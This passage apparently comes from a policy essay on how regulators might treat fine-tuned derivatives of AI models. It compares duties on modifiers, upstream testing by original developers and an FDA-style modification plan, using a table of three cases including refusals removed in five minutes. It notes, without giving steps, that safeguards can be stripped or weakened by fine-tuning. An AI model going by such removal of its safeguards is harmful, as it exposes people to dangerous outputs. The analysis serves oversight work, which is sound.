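Modifiers covered by the rule would have to register with the authorities and show that the risk remained acceptable or that they had reduced it, for example by adding new safeguards. The original developer could spare them this by showing that the model was too weak to pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

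This trigger targets the change that compute thresholds are worst at detecting, and it doesn't apply to most modifiers. But it also gives modifiers a reason not to test their models. Harmless fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals, and a company that never tests for this has not altered the safeguards knowingly. The backstop only partly fixes this, because the company may have no other reason to suspect a problem. A short mandatory test of compliance with harmful requests would help, but it would add work for everyone who had to run it. The rule also would not stop someone from uploading an altered model anonymously.

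### Requiring the original developer to test modified versions

All the options so far put duties on the modifier. Regulators could instead require the original developer to fine-tune its own model as an outsider might and test the results before release. OpenAI did this voluntarily with gpt-oss. Williams and colleagues expect some regulation of this kind to be necessary. They would require developers to identify which modifications are likely to create unacceptable risks and add safeguards where feasible.

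One developer's tests can cover thousands of later derivatives. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue for placing duties on the original developers of general-purpose models because they can usually reduce risks at the lowest cost. Developers of closed models could also monitor their customers' fine-tuning or limit its size. These controls are mostly impractical for open-weight models, which people can download and alter on their own computers.

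The main objection is that developers can't foresee every modification. Ideally, a developer would calculate the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon.

The objection is weak for the removal of refusals, which developers should expect, and for current reasoning methods, which they can try themselves. It is stronger for a large later training run. Moonshot, for example, could not reasonably have done a run as large as Cursor's just to find out what a customer might do with Kimi K2.5, and it could not have trained on data that only Cursor had.

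According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan for future modifications when it authorises a medical device. The manufacturer can then retrain the device's software without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure and the new version meets criteria set in advance.

A model developer could similarly publish the range of fine-tuning it had tested, and anyone who went beyond that range would have to do their own tests. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers specify such limits. The comparison is imperfect because a device manufacturer controls its own retraining, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights may not have read the developer's limits, so a rule for modifiers would still be necessary.

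Under upstream duties, a developer that wants to release a model also has little reason to try hard to make it dangerous in testing, since a weak attempt produces a reassuring result. Outside testers could repeat the work, but that would cost more. Williams and colleagues warn that developers might respond to these duties by forbidding too many modifications. A company could also create a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules bar it from doing itself.

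### The same three cases under each rule

The table compares the options using three examples from earlier sections. In the first, someone removes a model's refusals in five minutes. In the second, an outside company gives a base model reasoning training like that of R1-Zero, at about 0.5% of pretraining compute. In the third, a company spends 34% of the original compute on more of the same kind of web text, with little effect. The entries are for a base model that is already regulated. Most entries are judgements, because nobody has applied these tests to all three cases.

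| Rule | Refusals removed | Reasoning improved | Costly run with little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third criterion | Not new | Not new | New |
| Capability profiles | Probably not new | Probably new | Not new |
| CAPA on general questions | Probably not new | Depends on how the model answers | Probably not new |
| Compute or consequence scan | New | New if the scan finds a major risk | New, unless strong evidence shows otherwise |
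| Any change to the weights | New | New | New |
| Altered safeguards, with a backstop | Modifier has duties | Duties if the risk could be unacceptable | Duties only if the compute counts as heavy |
| Testing by the original developer | Developer can test this cheaply | Developer can test known methods | Little for the developer to find |

The one-third criterion identifies only the high-compute run as a new model, though that run matters least to anyone using the model. Capability profiles do better on the second and third cases but still miss the loss of refusals, which the hybrid test detects. The hybrid test also treats crossing the compute threshold as sufficient reason to call a derivative a new model, so the company with the high-compute run would have to prove that little had changed, perhaps with a capability profile.

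CAPA's result for the reasoning model depends on whether the tester lets the models reason before answering. If the tester reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D right after the question, R1-Zero might look almost unchanged, because much of what it gained depended on long answers. If both models reason first, the difference should be much larger, at least on difficult mathematics.

Better measurement wouldn't resolve every disagreement about the second case. A company choosing a model for engineering calculations would want documentation of such a large improvement, even if it created no danger. A regulator concerned with weapons or hacking would care only if the improvement carried over to those subjects. So the same derivative could reasonably need new documentation but not a new safety assessment.
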